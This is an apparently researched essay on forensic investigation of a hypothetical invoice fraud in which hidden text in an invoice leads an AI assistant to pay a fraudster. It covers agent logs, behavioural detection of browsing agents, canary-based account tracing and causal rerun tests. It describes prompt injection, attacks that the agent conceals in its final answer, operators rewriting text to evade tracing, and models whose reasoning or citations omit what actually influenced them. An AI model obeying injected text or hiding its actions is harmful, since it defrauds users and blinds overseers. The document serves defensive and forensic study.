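Some of the evidence supports this. People approved less than half as many unsafe requests when Hossain and colleagues gave them better information, so people can use a good warning. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people supervised recordings of a web agent and almost always examined its action when it explicitly asked for confirmation. People also sometimes skip checks knowingly. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.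 *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found 80 that involved automatic approval. Some users had switched it on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

The argument is much weaker when the warning is vague or the screen gives no sign of trouble. The same analysis found 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed it in its final answer, so even a user who read that answer carefully would not have learned of the attack. A designer who sends a user hundreds of routine prompts shares responsibility for the user's habit of accepting them.

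Payment rules have their own threshold for a customer's carelessness, gross negligence. Under any standard, the wording of the warning matters, and someone must have kept a record of it. A warning that the owner's firm has never paid the account on this invoice, and that the supplier's last eleven payments went to a different one, gives her a specific reason to stop and telephone the supplier, which a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" does not. An owner who clicked past the specific warning would be hard to defend. In variant B, she saw only "the usual supplier payment" and received no such warning.

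## Can investigators tell what the agent did from what the user did?

Investigators have to establish which acts were the owner's before anyone can call her careless. With access to the computer where the assistant ran, they can often do this, because some assistants store a detailed record of what they do. A bank, by contrast, has only its own side of a web session, and the techniques for spotting an agent from that side have so far worked mainly in controlled tests.

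### A disk before and after

Gruber and Hilgert believe theirs is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, which let them copy the whole disk before and after the assistant performed a single action. A program then listed every file that was created, deleted or renamed, or whose contents or timestamp changed. After they filtered out the operating system's background activity, the remaining changes were the traces of that action. They had already read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data, and afterwards they checked the contents of the changed files against what they had typed.

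An investigator can use the resulting catalogue to infer which action produced a file found on someone's laptop. This is less reliable for an agent than for ordinary software. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks instead. A missing scheduled job therefore does not show that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings, credentials and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, but the model's choice of tools and the notes it wrote for itself varied.

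The study sorts these traces, which forensic specialists call artefacts, into five classes:

| Class of artefact | What it covers | What it might contain in the invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | The model's recorded reasoning | A note on why the agent used new bank details |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent is and what it may do | The permission to pay invoices under £1,000 |
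| Knowledge and recall | What the agent has stored from earlier work | An account number remembered for the supplier |
| Communication | Messages in and out, and the channels that carried them | The words "the usual supplier payment" |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did | The payment call and the bank's reply |

One file can belong to several classes. A transcript, for example, holds messages, actions and often some reasoning, which is why Gruber and Hilgert call it the richest artefact in the system. They tested the scheme against published lists of artefacts from two other AI systems, and every AI-specific artefact fitted. The test was easy to pass, since classes this broad would fit most artefacts. The scheme is more useful as a checklist, because an investigator who finds nothing in one class knows to ask why.

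### What the agent could do, and what it knew

Investigators start with the agent's settings and permissions. If the agent had no way to make a payment, they can rule it out as the source of a disputed one. OpenClaw's main settings file lists the model, the permissions and the channels through which people can reach the agent. Older versions of the file survive as dated backups, so investigators can use the last backup before the payment as an approximate record of the settings in force at the time. The backups might support or contradict an owner's claim that she had always required approval for payments.

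Even with the backups, investigators have no explicit history of which tools the model had at a given moment, because OpenClaw doesn't keep one. Gruber and Hilgert found lists of available tools in the runtime logs, but the entries did not name a session, so the two researchers had to match entries to sessions by time.

Investigators also need to know what information the agent had when it acted. OpenClaw's memory consists mainly of text files, including daily notes, a longer-term memory and a profile of the user, and these files change as the agent works. If the agent saved a false account number in March and used it in May, an investigator who reads only the May conversation will see a payment to the wrong account but not what caused it.

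OpenClaw does not save the complete text that the model read before each action, so the investigator has to piece it together. When the agent reads or edits a file with its own tools, the transcript records the operation and the contents involved, but it would not show a change the owner made by hand in a text editor. In long conversations, OpenClaw replaces older parts with a summary to save space. The transcript marks where this happened, but from then on the agent may have worked without details that the investigator can still read.

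### Messages the user did not see or write

After establishing the settings and memory, the investigator examines the conversation. OpenClaw stores each incoming message with its time. Messages from Telegram also include the sender's name, handle and account number. In a case like Natalie's, where a stranger gave confirmations that should have come from the owner, sender details like these would show the mistake at once.

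The stored transcript contains more than the conversation on the user's screen, sometimes including the model's intermediate reasoning. With Google's Gemini models, OpenClaw forwarded only the text marked as the final answer, but it did not enforce that filter for models that return their reasoning in a separate form. An investigator therefore needs to know which model was running before stating what the owner could read. Otherwise the transcript in variant B could count against her simply because it contains the fraudster's account number.

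A label in the transcripts can mislead in a similar way. OpenClaw can pass part of a job to a subagent, a temporary helper with its own transcript. The parent agent writes the helper's instructions, but the helper's transcript labels them as coming from the "user". Suppose the agent that reads the owner's mail starts a helper and tells it to pay £940 to the new account. Someone who read only the helper's transcript would see what looks like a direct order from the owner, including the fraudster's bank details.

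Investigators can correct this error using the parent's transcript, which records the call that started the helper, the task it received and an identifier for the new session. OpenClaw's index of sessions may also name the parent. Gruber and Hilgert found that the helper's transcript often remained on disk even after a clean-up had removed its index entry, so an investigator can find it with nothing alongside to show where it came from. *Audit history*, in OpenClaw's current documentation, describes a newer identity record that links a helper's run to its parent's. Users have to switch this record on, and a two-person firm probably would not have done so before it had a reason to.

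### Pairing each action with its result

The transcript is most useful for establishing what the agent did. Each tool call has an identifier, the tool's name and the exact details the agent supplied. The result has the same identifier, the time, the tool's output and an error flag. In variant A, an investigator could match the call that ordered a £940 payment to a particular account with the result showing that the payment had gone through. Matching calls with results also helps the investigator distinguish attempts from completed actions, which matters if the agent tried to pay twice or if the owner finished by hand what the agent had failed to do.

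The runtime logs provide a check on the transcript. They record the start and end of each tool call under the same identifier as the transcript, so a call that appears only in the logs suggests that somebody altered the transcript. However, OpenClaw deleted log files older than 24 hours in the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, and its documentation still gives that limit. In variant A the owner may hear from her supplier a month later, well past the limit. The clean-up also runs when the program starts, so an investigator who restarts a stopped assistant could erase the logs she needs. Copying the disk first avoids this.

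In the version studied, deleting a session left its transcript on the disk. The software only removed the session from the index and added the word "deleted" and a time to the transcript's file name. An investigator could therefore read the conversation and see when someone had deleted it. Deleting a session the day after the bank called would look suspicious, but the timing would mean little if the owner cleared her history every Friday.

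OpenClaw has since moved its transcripts to a database, according to its *Session state on disk*, and the files that Gruber and Hilgert catalogued are leftovers from older installations. OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* says that deleted sessions are kept in compressed archives, which have no age limit by default but may be deleted if storage runs short. An investigator who followed the study's file paths on a current installation might find an empty folder and wrongly conclude that the agent had done nothing.

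The newer software also keeps an audit ledger of which tools ran and when. The ledger omits the details of each call, so for the invoice fraud it could show that the agent used its payment tool but not who received the money. The documentation warns that "Absence of a row proves nothing", because a crash or an overloaded queue can lose entries.

### Instructed, inferred or started by the agent

Attribution comes last in Gruber and Hilgert's procedure because it involves interpreting the evidence rather than finding more. The investigator works backwards from a tool call, through any recorded reasoning, to whatever prompted the call, which may be a message, a stored memory, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier conclusions. She then places the act in one of four classes.

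If the owner wrote "pay invoice 118 today" and the agent paid it, she directly instructed the act. If she wrote "deal with this month's bills" and the agent chose to settle one of them early, the agent derived the act from an ambiguous instruction. If the agent cancelled a software subscription nobody had mentioned, it started the act itself. If the transcript is missing or supports more than one of these readings, the act is indeterminate. An investigator should be willing to call an act indeterminate, because a confident but wrong guess can deny the owner a refund or damage her reputation.

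The classification covers only the user and the agent, which is a problem in fraud cases because it leaves no place for an outsider. In variant A, the owner had given the agent permission to pay her supplier, and the fraudster supplied the account number. Calling the payment instructed would make the owner responsible for a choice she never made, and saying that the agent started it would leave out the fraudster. An investigator would do better to attribute each part of the act separately. The decision to pay an invoice came from the standing permission, and the destination came from the invoice. The investigator would still need to establish that the hidden text caused the change of destination, and the agent's recorded reasoning is uncertain evidence of that.

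### An agent that leaves almost nothing

OpenClaw is a favourable case for investigators because it stores its transcripts, although it does so to continue conversations later rather than to provide evidence. Other agents store much less.

*Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) examines a framework in which several agents solve a task by exchanging messages. The researchers gave it three small jobs, such as writing a program to count prime numbers. The user supplied an opening message, and an agent called UserProxyAgent then continued the conversation in the user's place. After three messages, the researchers stopped the program and saved the contents of the disk and working memory and a recording of the network traffic.

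The disk and network traffic showed that somebody had installed and used AutoGen, but revealed little about what it had done. The traffic was encrypted, and AutoGen's developers had withdrawn the logging function that would have recorded each exchange. Walker and colleagues found fragments of the model's replies in working memory after some tasks but not others, and recovered no structured record of actions. They left for future work the question of whether the traces could separate a person's prompts from an agent's. The opening message survived in the script on the disk, but nothing reliably showed who had written the later messages.

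Gruber and Hilgert note that Walker and colleagues did not treat reasoning or structured action records as kinds of evidence to look for, so part of the gap may come from how they searched. Still, the conditions favored finding evidence, because the researchers saved the working memory immediately after each task. An investigator who arrives a week later will find it overwritten or lost in a restart. If the two-person firm had built its invoice agent on this version of AutoGen, the owner would have had very little evidence to show her bank.

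### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

A bank can observe how somebody uses its website, but it normally cannot examine the customer's laptop. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether a website can recognise an agent from how it uses the site. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each visited it about 1,000 times. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 human sessions.

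Scripts on the pages recorded each visitor's browser fingerprint (technical details such as screen size, fonts and number of processor cores) and behaviour (how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse). Wang and colleagues trained a program to sort sessions into eight groups, one for people and one for each agent. They scored it with F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications and reaches 1 when there are neither. The program scored 0.82 using the browser fingerprint alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone.

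A person's pointer travels across the screen, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to what they were about to click. Three of the agents pasted text into forms, and Claude usually filled a field without any keystrokes. The agents that typed left gaps of a few thousandths of a second between keys, and these gaps varied very little. People typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

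The near-perfect score depended on familiar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the program on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. These scores count errors in telling the seven agents apart as well as errors in telling agents from people, so they do not measure how often the program would mistake a customer for an agent. Adding the browser fingerprint brought the score back above 0.93, but a bank may not be able to use that remedy. The fingerprints mostly reflected the computers the agents ran on, and the students had used different ones. An agent working in the owner's browser would have the same fingerprint as the owner.

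The method has other limits. It can identify only agents that were in its training data. Developers can make agents type and move the pointer more like people, and some will have reasons to. The students are also a narrow sample, and customers who are older or who control the pointer with software might behave differently. For an investigation after the event, the most serious limit is that the bank must have recorded the behaviour at the time, because investigators cannot recover mouse movements from a payment log.

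Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks after Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, a commonly used defence. Most of the agents were not trying to hide. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves. A bank that relies on agents to identify themselves would therefore have treated most of these sessions as ordinary visits.

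### From an agent to an account

Behaviour can suggest that an agent was at work without revealing whose it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find out when the agent's model runs on a provider's servers. The provider has logs that connect every exchange with the model to a customer account, but it cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. The person harmed can see what the agent did to them but cannot connect it to an account.

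The proposed method connects the two with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read and pass to its model. An authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team places the canary where it expects the agent to find it, perhaps as an unusual reference number in a support message, and records when the agent reads it. The provider then searches its logs from around that time for the same content. A match identifies the session and the account.

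A plain reference number works well when nobody is trying to evade the search. In tests with simulated conversations and web servers, the provider recovered every code that reached the model. Some codes would never reach it, because an agent's software may strip or summarise a page before the model reads it. An operator who expected the search could also have all incoming text rewritten, which would destroy an exact code.

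For such operators, *Who Owns This Agent?* uses properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's tone or the purpose and layout of a web page. Each property is common, so the authority secretly picks several and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them. The table gives the results with five properties. A match required three of them in conversations and four in the other settings. In the targeted attack, the operator knew the full list of possible properties, but not which five were in use, and rewrote any property on the list that appeared.

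| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found despite targeted rewriting | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Simulated hacking | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The detection rates for web pages and hacking may be somewhat inflated, because the marked material was longer than the unmarked material and gave the detector more to analyze. Rewriting also has a drawback for the operator. In a conversation test with nine properties, it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, and the provider still found 84.7% of the marked conversations.

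False matches are the greater worry for an innocent customer. Suppose 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the period searched. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, the provider would get about 150 wrong matches along with the right one. A stricter setting, which required six of nine properties to match, had a false-match rate of only 0.20%, which would give about 20 wrong matches, but it found 79.0% of the marked conversations. The method is meant to produce a list for people to review, and being on that list should not count as proof against anyone. An exact reference number is much less likely to produce false matches.

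The search also fails if the agent never reads the canary, if the operator runs the model on its own computers, or if the provider has not kept the logs. As designed, it suits an agent that is still active, such as one running a long scam, but would come too late for a single payment that went through last month.

Even a correct match identifies only an account. The appendix to *Who Owns This Agent?* notes that if hidden instructions hijacked an agent, the search would lead to the operator's account, although an outside attacker was the immediate cause. In the invoice fraud, the operator is the owner of the firm, who is also the victim. An investigator who stopped at the owner's account would wrongly treat the match as further evidence against the owner.

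### The invoice fraud under examination

Suppose that the two-person firm's assistant keeps transcripts as OpenClaw does, and that an investigator copies the laptop's disk before anyone restarts the program.

In variant A, the settings should show the standing permission, and the transcript should show the agent using it. If no message from the owner comes between the invoice and the payment, the investigator can establish that the agent sent the money and that the owner did not choose the destination in that conversation. She should also check the agent's memory and any earlier sessions in case the account number first appeared there. If the agent processes invoices on a schedule, she needs to act quickly, because OpenClaw by default removes the sessions of isolated scheduled runs from its active store after 24 hours.

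A sceptical bank could object that the owner controls the laptop and might have altered the transcript. Records outside her control would help answer this. If the bank had collected behavioural data, a pointer that jumped from field to field would suggest that software had filled in the form, though the existing tests do not cover banking pages. The assistant's provider might also have a copy of the exchange. *Who Owns This Agent?* counts any long enough string as a usable marker if it is unique within the period searched, so investigators might be able to search for the bank's payment reference. If the agent read the confirmation page, the reference should appear in the provider's logs under the firm's account. This would not require planting a canary in advance, but nobody has tested this use of the method.

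None of this would rule out that the owner was dishonest, because a dishonest owner's agent could produce the same transcript. To rule that out, the investigator would have to find out who sent the email and who controlled the receiving account.

In variant B, the investigator also needs to establish that a person gave the approval, because an agent working in the same browser might have been able to press the approval button. Pointer movements could help, if the page recorded them, since a person moves the pointer along a path to the button. The session as a whole would be harder to classify because the agent filled in the form and the owner made the last click, whereas Wang and colleagues tested sessions that belonged entirely to an agent or entirely to a person.

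OpenClaw's newer approval records can tie a decision to a particular run of the agent, which would prevent anyone from matching the owner's click to the wrong payment. The summary an investigator gets from these records omits the wording of the request, so she would need to recover it from the transcript or the approval screen. With the record and the wording, she could establish that the owner approved this payment and what description of it the owner saw. If the owner approved it in the bank's app, only the bank can supply the screen's text, which may have included the new account number.

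In variant C, the bank's behavioural evidence would accurately show human typing and pointer movements, because the owner made the payment herself, and this would make her look worse. A search of the provider's logs for the payment reference should find nothing, because the agent never saw the bank's page, so the only evidence left would be the conversation. Gruber and Hilgert's comparison includes an earlier study of the ChatGPT phone app, which stored chats on the device but kept almost no record of actions, since it took hardly any. An agent that only gives advice, as in variant C, might leave similar records.

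The investigator would search for the new account number and compare the times at which it appears. Suppose the assistant gave the owner the number at 10:02 and she entered it at the bank at 10:15. If the number otherwise appears in her mail, messages and files only in the invoice's hidden text, the assistant was very probably her source. If she had already received the same number in a text message the day before, the conversation would be much weaker evidence that she got it from the assistant.

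## Can an action be traced back to the text that caused it?

A transcript may show that the agent chose the fraudster's account but not why. The bank could accept that the agent sent the £940 but doubt that hidden text caused the payment, since agents also confuse suppliers and repeat old errors from memory. An investigator can make three kinds of finding about the text, and each needs different evidence.

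| Finding | What the investigator needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the fraudster's account number appears in a document the agent read before it paid | The contents of everything the agent read, in order | Whether the agent took the number from that document |
| Citation: the agent named that document as its source | The agent's stored citation, and a table linking the citation's label to a record | Whether the agent named its real reason |
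| Influence: the document changed what the agent did | Many reruns with and without the text, from the same starting point | Whether the owner had allowed the document to have that effect |

"The agent got the number from the invoice" could mean any of these, so a report should specify which one the investigator established.

### A number in an earlier document

An occurrence finding is the easiest to make and to check. The investigator searches for the exact account number in everything the agent received before the payment and lists every record that contains it. Later records that repeat the number, such as the bank's confirmation, don't count because the agent could not have copied it from them.

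A match is stronger evidence when the value is more unusual. The sum of £940 might appear in a dozen places for innocent reasons, but a sort code and account number together are long enough that an agent would almost never produce them by chance. If they appear only in the invoice's hidden text, they must have reached the payment from there by some route. This comes close to showing, without rerunning anything, that the hidden text influenced which account details were used.

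The weak point is the claim that the number appeared nowhere else, because the investigator may not have everything the model read. A match also doesn't explain why the agent preferred the new details to the ones it had used for this supplier before. It may have obeyed a hidden command or treated the newer details as a correction.

### What "in-3" refers to

A citation finding looks stronger because the agent itself cites the document. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such findings properly from saved records. It used 64 cases from AgentDojo, a test environment with a simulated bank. Before using a tool, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the labels of the inputs it relied on.

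In one case, the agent reads a bill and then makes a transfer. The record of the reading step contains the recipient's account number. The agent submits the same number to the payment tool, and its stored citation is "in-3".

The evidence left out the user's request, so an investigator cannot tell whether the number was in it. She can search the earlier records for the number, and she will find it in the bill. It is harder to tell which record the agent cited, because that depends on what "in-3" means. Yun and colleagues prepared one version of the evidence with a table linking "in-3" to the bill and one version without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that read the evidence, named the bill both times. The table supported that answer, but without it the model had only guessed correctly.

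The answer depended on the table in 28 of the 64 cases:

| Reader | Linking table | Rightly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Even if a reader guesses right in 22 of 26 cases, nobody with only the reader's evidence could tell which four answers were wrong, and there would be no record to show anyone who challenged any of the 26. Asking another model doesn't solve this. In 11 cases without the table, both readers gave the same correct answer without evidence to support it, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

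Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that matched the numbers and looked up the labels. It was right in all 64 cases, with or without the table, because it gave no answer when the link was missing. For such questions, an investigator should use the simple program and keep the language model for evidence that needs interpretation.

The experiment covered 13 banking tasks and involved no human investigators. The researchers removed the table themselves, so the results don't show how often real systems lose it. Their agents produced citations only because the researchers had asked for them, and many assistants will leave no citation to interpret.

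### Replaying the session

An investigator can test whether hidden text influenced an agent by running the session again without it and checking whether the agent still pays the fraudster. But the agent may behave differently even when the investigator changes nothing, as OpenClaw did with repeated reminder requests. Gruber and Hilgert give three reasons: the model picks its words partly at random; the agent's memory and files, which are part of its context, have changed since the event; and outside services give different answers on different days.

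Turning off a model's randomness doesn't always make its output repeatable. With the temperature setting at zero, a model should always pick the likeliest next word, but Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models still vary. Computers round their results as they add long lists of numbers, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many requests the provider is processing together. The small difference can change which word the model picks. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting. A model running alone on the investigator's own computer with a fixed random seed does repeat itself exactly, but this doesn't help if the firm's assistant used a hosted model.

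Yun and colleagues tried a removal test and found only one suitable case. They ran it twice unchanged and twice with the suspect input removed. The harmful act did not happen in any of the four runs, so the test could not show whether the input mattered.

A bank that reruns the session 20 times without a theft may have shown very little about whether the hidden text caused the payment. If the text works on 5% of attempts, the chance that 20 perfectly faithful reruns all fail to reproduce the payment is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. An investigator would need 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the payment at least once.

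Developers can avoid the randomness by recording a session and playing it back. Chawla and Koul's tool *Chronicle* (2026) saves the model's replies and the tools' results, then returns the saved versions during playback instead of calling the model and tools again. In tests on six recorded failures, playback gave identical results across 20 repetitions. For a faithful playback, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires the same task, starting state, code and settings, and a surrounding program that behaves identically when given identical inputs. The recording must include every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the session, and the software must check that each one is returned in the right place. A small firm's assistant would probably not meet the recording requirement, because the owner can edit the assistant's memory files without leaving an entry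 in the transcript.

Even a perfect playback wouldn't show which text influenced the model, because it only repeats the payment order already in the recording. To test a cause, the investigator has to change the input and let the model respond again, which brings back the randomness in its responses.

### Comparing many reruns

Shah accepts the randomness and measures it. His software restores the agent's state just before a chosen step, changes one thing, such as the text of a tool result, and lets the agent continue many times. The investigator then compares how often the bad outcome occurs with and without the change. For the invoice fraud:

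effect = P(agent pays the fraudster, original invoice) − P(agent pays the fraudster, hidden text removed)

Suppose that the agent pays the fraudster in 30 of 100 reruns with the hidden text and in none of 100 without it. This suggests that the text caused the actual payment, even though it fails in most reruns, because none of the 30 payments would have happened without it. The result would be weaker for an act the agent sometimes performs unprompted, such as paying a genuine invoice early. If it paid early in 30 reruns with the text and 20 without, the text would account for about a third of the 30 early payments, assuming that it never discouraged one.

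Finding the step where things went wrong is harder. Shah describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with an injected demand for a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it and then issues the refund. The payment call only carries out the decision made in the step before. Rerunning the agent from an early, irrelevant step can also change the outcome, because every later decision is made again. Shah therefore looks for the last step from which a rerun still makes a clear difference, since the agent is committed after that. If two steps cause the harm only in combination, the software divides the effect between them. In one test where the total effect was known to be 0.91, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and almost nothing to an irrelevant one.

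Shah had planted the causes in these artificial examples. His demonstrations used simulated tools, and an investigator would need a simulated bank, because she can't repeat a real £940 payment a hundred times. She would also need the agent's exact state, which the firm's records may not contain.

The exact state exists at the moment the agent acts, and *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to run a similar test before each tool call. The software gives a second copy of the agent the same history, but first rewrites the outside text to weaken anything that works as a command while keeping the facts. If the copy no longer proposes roughly the same action, the software treats the original action as a likely result of injection. It stopped every standard attack in two sets of tests. When attackers knew the defence and optimised their text against it, 6.6% of attacks succeeded on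 Google's Gemini 2.5.

### Documents that are supposed to matter

Evidence that a text influenced an action doesn't show that anything improper happened. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks it up with a banking tool, so the tool's output influences the transfer, but the user still chose Alice. An agent that pays invoices likewise has to take the sum, and sometimes the bank details, from the invoice.

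Ahad and colleagues built 24 sets of matched cases. Within each set, the action and the user's permission stayed the same, but one necessary detail came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored influence by removing each source in turn and measuring how much support the action lost. Moving the detail to the tool made the harmless action look more like an attack in all 24 sets, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than making the action unauthorised did.

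They also tested AttriGuard on their cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are far worse than those He and colleagues report, probably because the cases are harder. The unauthorised actions used the same tool as the authorised ones and changed only a detail such as the recipient, as in the invoice fraud. He and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are harder to stop. They also exclude cases in which the user lets an outside document decide the critical detail entirely, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file".

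If the owner had given the agent standing permission to pay whatever account an invoice listed, the fraud would come close to that exclusion. An investigator could prove that the invoice determined which account was paid, but the bank could reply that the owner had asked the agent to follow the invoice. It would be more useful to show that hidden text made the agent replace account details the owner had already approved for that supplier.

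### Software that names the source

An investigator could use software to find the source in the transcript instead of rerunning the agent. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a question about an action and selects the earlier step that answers it. Three small language models each compare the agent's action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, and measure how strongly each earlier passage favours the real action, giving more weight to passages relevant to the question. If the three models agree on a source, the system selects it; otherwise, another model chooses among their leading candidates.

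The system found the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions, against 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models in the comparison. The results varied widely with the question:

| Question about the action | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a particular value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
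| What lay behind an unsafe act? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The most important question in the invoice fraud is where the account number came from, and the new system is worst at tracing particular values. In 73.3% of its errors on such questions, it chose a later mention of the value instead of the place where the value first became relevant. In variant C, it could name the agent's message to the owner and miss the invoice that led to it. A plain search for the number would list both, in order. The system's high scores on questions about unsafe acts are more encouraging, since those questions included tracing an act back to an injected instruction.

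Some actions don't have one indisputable source. When two reviewers checked the benchmark's 1,396 answers, at least one reviewer questioned 246, usually because another source was also plausible. Liu and colleagues caution that their system describes the visible history but does not prove what caused the model's choice or assign responsibility.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of a value from the source of a decision. In one simulated attack, an agent was handling refunds for a shop when a tool's response included a false note that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, found that they matched, and refunded another $3,612.59. A search for false account numbers would have found nothing, because the payment details were genuine and the false note supplied only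 the reason to pay again.

One method splits an action into parts, such as the operation, the recipient and the amount. For each part, a model identifies what supplied the value and what guided the decision, and ordinary code checks that the passages the model quotes exist. The method blocks an action if an outside source materially changed a part without support from the user's task, and that source also either gave directions it had no authority to give or conflicted with other evidence.

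The researchers tested this on 3,112 saved actions from attacked and clean sessions, cutting off each record just before the action. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the method caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. With GPT-5.5, it caught 89% and wrongly blocked 22% in Claude Code sessions, and caught 68% and wrongly blocked 14% in sessions of OpenAI's Codex.

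These rates determine how much a positive result should raise an investigator's confidence that an action served an attack. A positive result multiplies the odds by about 11 to 14 with Sonnet 5, but only by four or five with GPT-5.5. An investigator who started at even odds would end up more than 90% confident with Sonnet 5 and about 80% confident with GPT-5.5. The rates may not apply to a simple invoice fraud, because the test included only successful attacks with at least two steps. The method can also miss a false claim presented as ordinary data if nothing else in the record contradicts it. Injected text can mislead the AI tools that investigators use to examine it.

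### Finding where the text came in

The entry point is where malicious content first entered the agent's system. Finding it lets the owner remove the content before it does more harm. In a detailed transcript, the entry point is usually the tool result that contains the text, but other applications keep much less detailed logs.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports, gave a user a report with false information. From the log, an analyst could rule out an invented answer and tampered web pages, which left the application's own collection of documents as the suspected source. The log did not record which line of the program had brought in the false text, and 1,895 calls in the program might have done so. Using the log to discard irrelevant parts of the program still left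 1,518 calls, which would have taken hours to check by hand.

Cai and colleagues' tool, Origin, maps in advance how data can move through a program and groups the program's functions by the sources they use, such as web pages or stored memory. Developers have to label some of the functions, between 2.4% and 8.9% in the five applications tested. The analyst can then ask, for example, how stored documents could reach the text given to the model, and narrow the answer to a particular path. In all eight incidents they examined, the analyst ended with one candidate, which was correct. Five incidents took two queries and the other three took four.

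In one incident, an attacker's message entered the stored history of Quivr, a chat assistant, and affected a later conversation with somebody else. The analyst connected the two events because both used the same database table.

Origin finds a line of code, which may load hundreds of documents. If the program logged what that line loaded, the analyst can identify the poisoned file. Otherwise, developers learn where to add a log entry for next time, which doesn't help the current victim. Origin also does not cover agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses each step as it goes, because the code alone does not determine which tool brought the text in. The invoice agent works this way, so its owner would still depend on the transcript.

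### Is the agent's own explanation evidence?

Asking the agent why it paid is quick but proves little, because the question starts a new run with a different context. He et al. also warn that a compromised model can invent a justification for what it did.

Reasoning that the agent recorded at the time is better evidence, but it is often incomplete. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model's provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert report that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries, sometimes with an encrypted record that investigators cannot read. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive. But even a clear summary may omit what influenced the model. Gruber and Hilgert cite two 2025 studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues, as evidence that reasoning models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their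 answers.

In newer experiments, Yun and colleagues ran 54 attacked sessions while developing their tests. Four led to an unauthorised act, all during the same bill-paying task. In all four, the agent's citation for the harmful step left out the input that carried the attack, although in two of them the agent had cited that input earlier. An investigator who trusted those citations would have wrongly ruled out the document that contained the attack. Four incidents with one model are too few to show how often this happens.

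The agent's explanation can also make readers overconfident. In the 64 cases where the two AI readers saw only the log of tool calls, they made no unsupported claims about what the agent had cited. When Yun and colleagues added the agent's explanation but not the linking table, Luna made 27 such claims and Sonnet made 28. The explanation also didn't help them find the account number or other disputed value. Luna's correct answers fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

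An investigator should give more weight to what an agent's written reasoning includes than to what it omits. If the agent wrote that it was switching to the invoice's new bank details and then paid that account, the reasoning, the invoice and the payment support one another. If the reasoning doesn't include the invoice, the invoice may still have caused the payment.

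## Did the user consent to what the assistant did?

Suppose an investigator has proved that hidden text changed the account number. The owner's opponents can still argue that she agreed to the payment, because she installed the agent, connected it to her bank and told it to pay invoices. She will answer that she agreed only to pay her suppliers. Payment law has its own test of consent, but the same dispute arises in agency, contract and criminal law.

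The argument for holding the user responsible is that she picked the agent, set its limits and could have switched it off, whereas a shop that deals with it can't see her instructions. She also keeps the benefit when the agent does well, so it seems unfair to let her disown its actions only when it does badly.

The user can argue that she gave the agent access only for a particular purpose. Someone who gives a courier her house keys to collect a parcel has not agreed to let a stranger send him upstairs for the jewellery. On this view, only her instructions determine what the agent was allowed to do, even if her login enabled it to do more.

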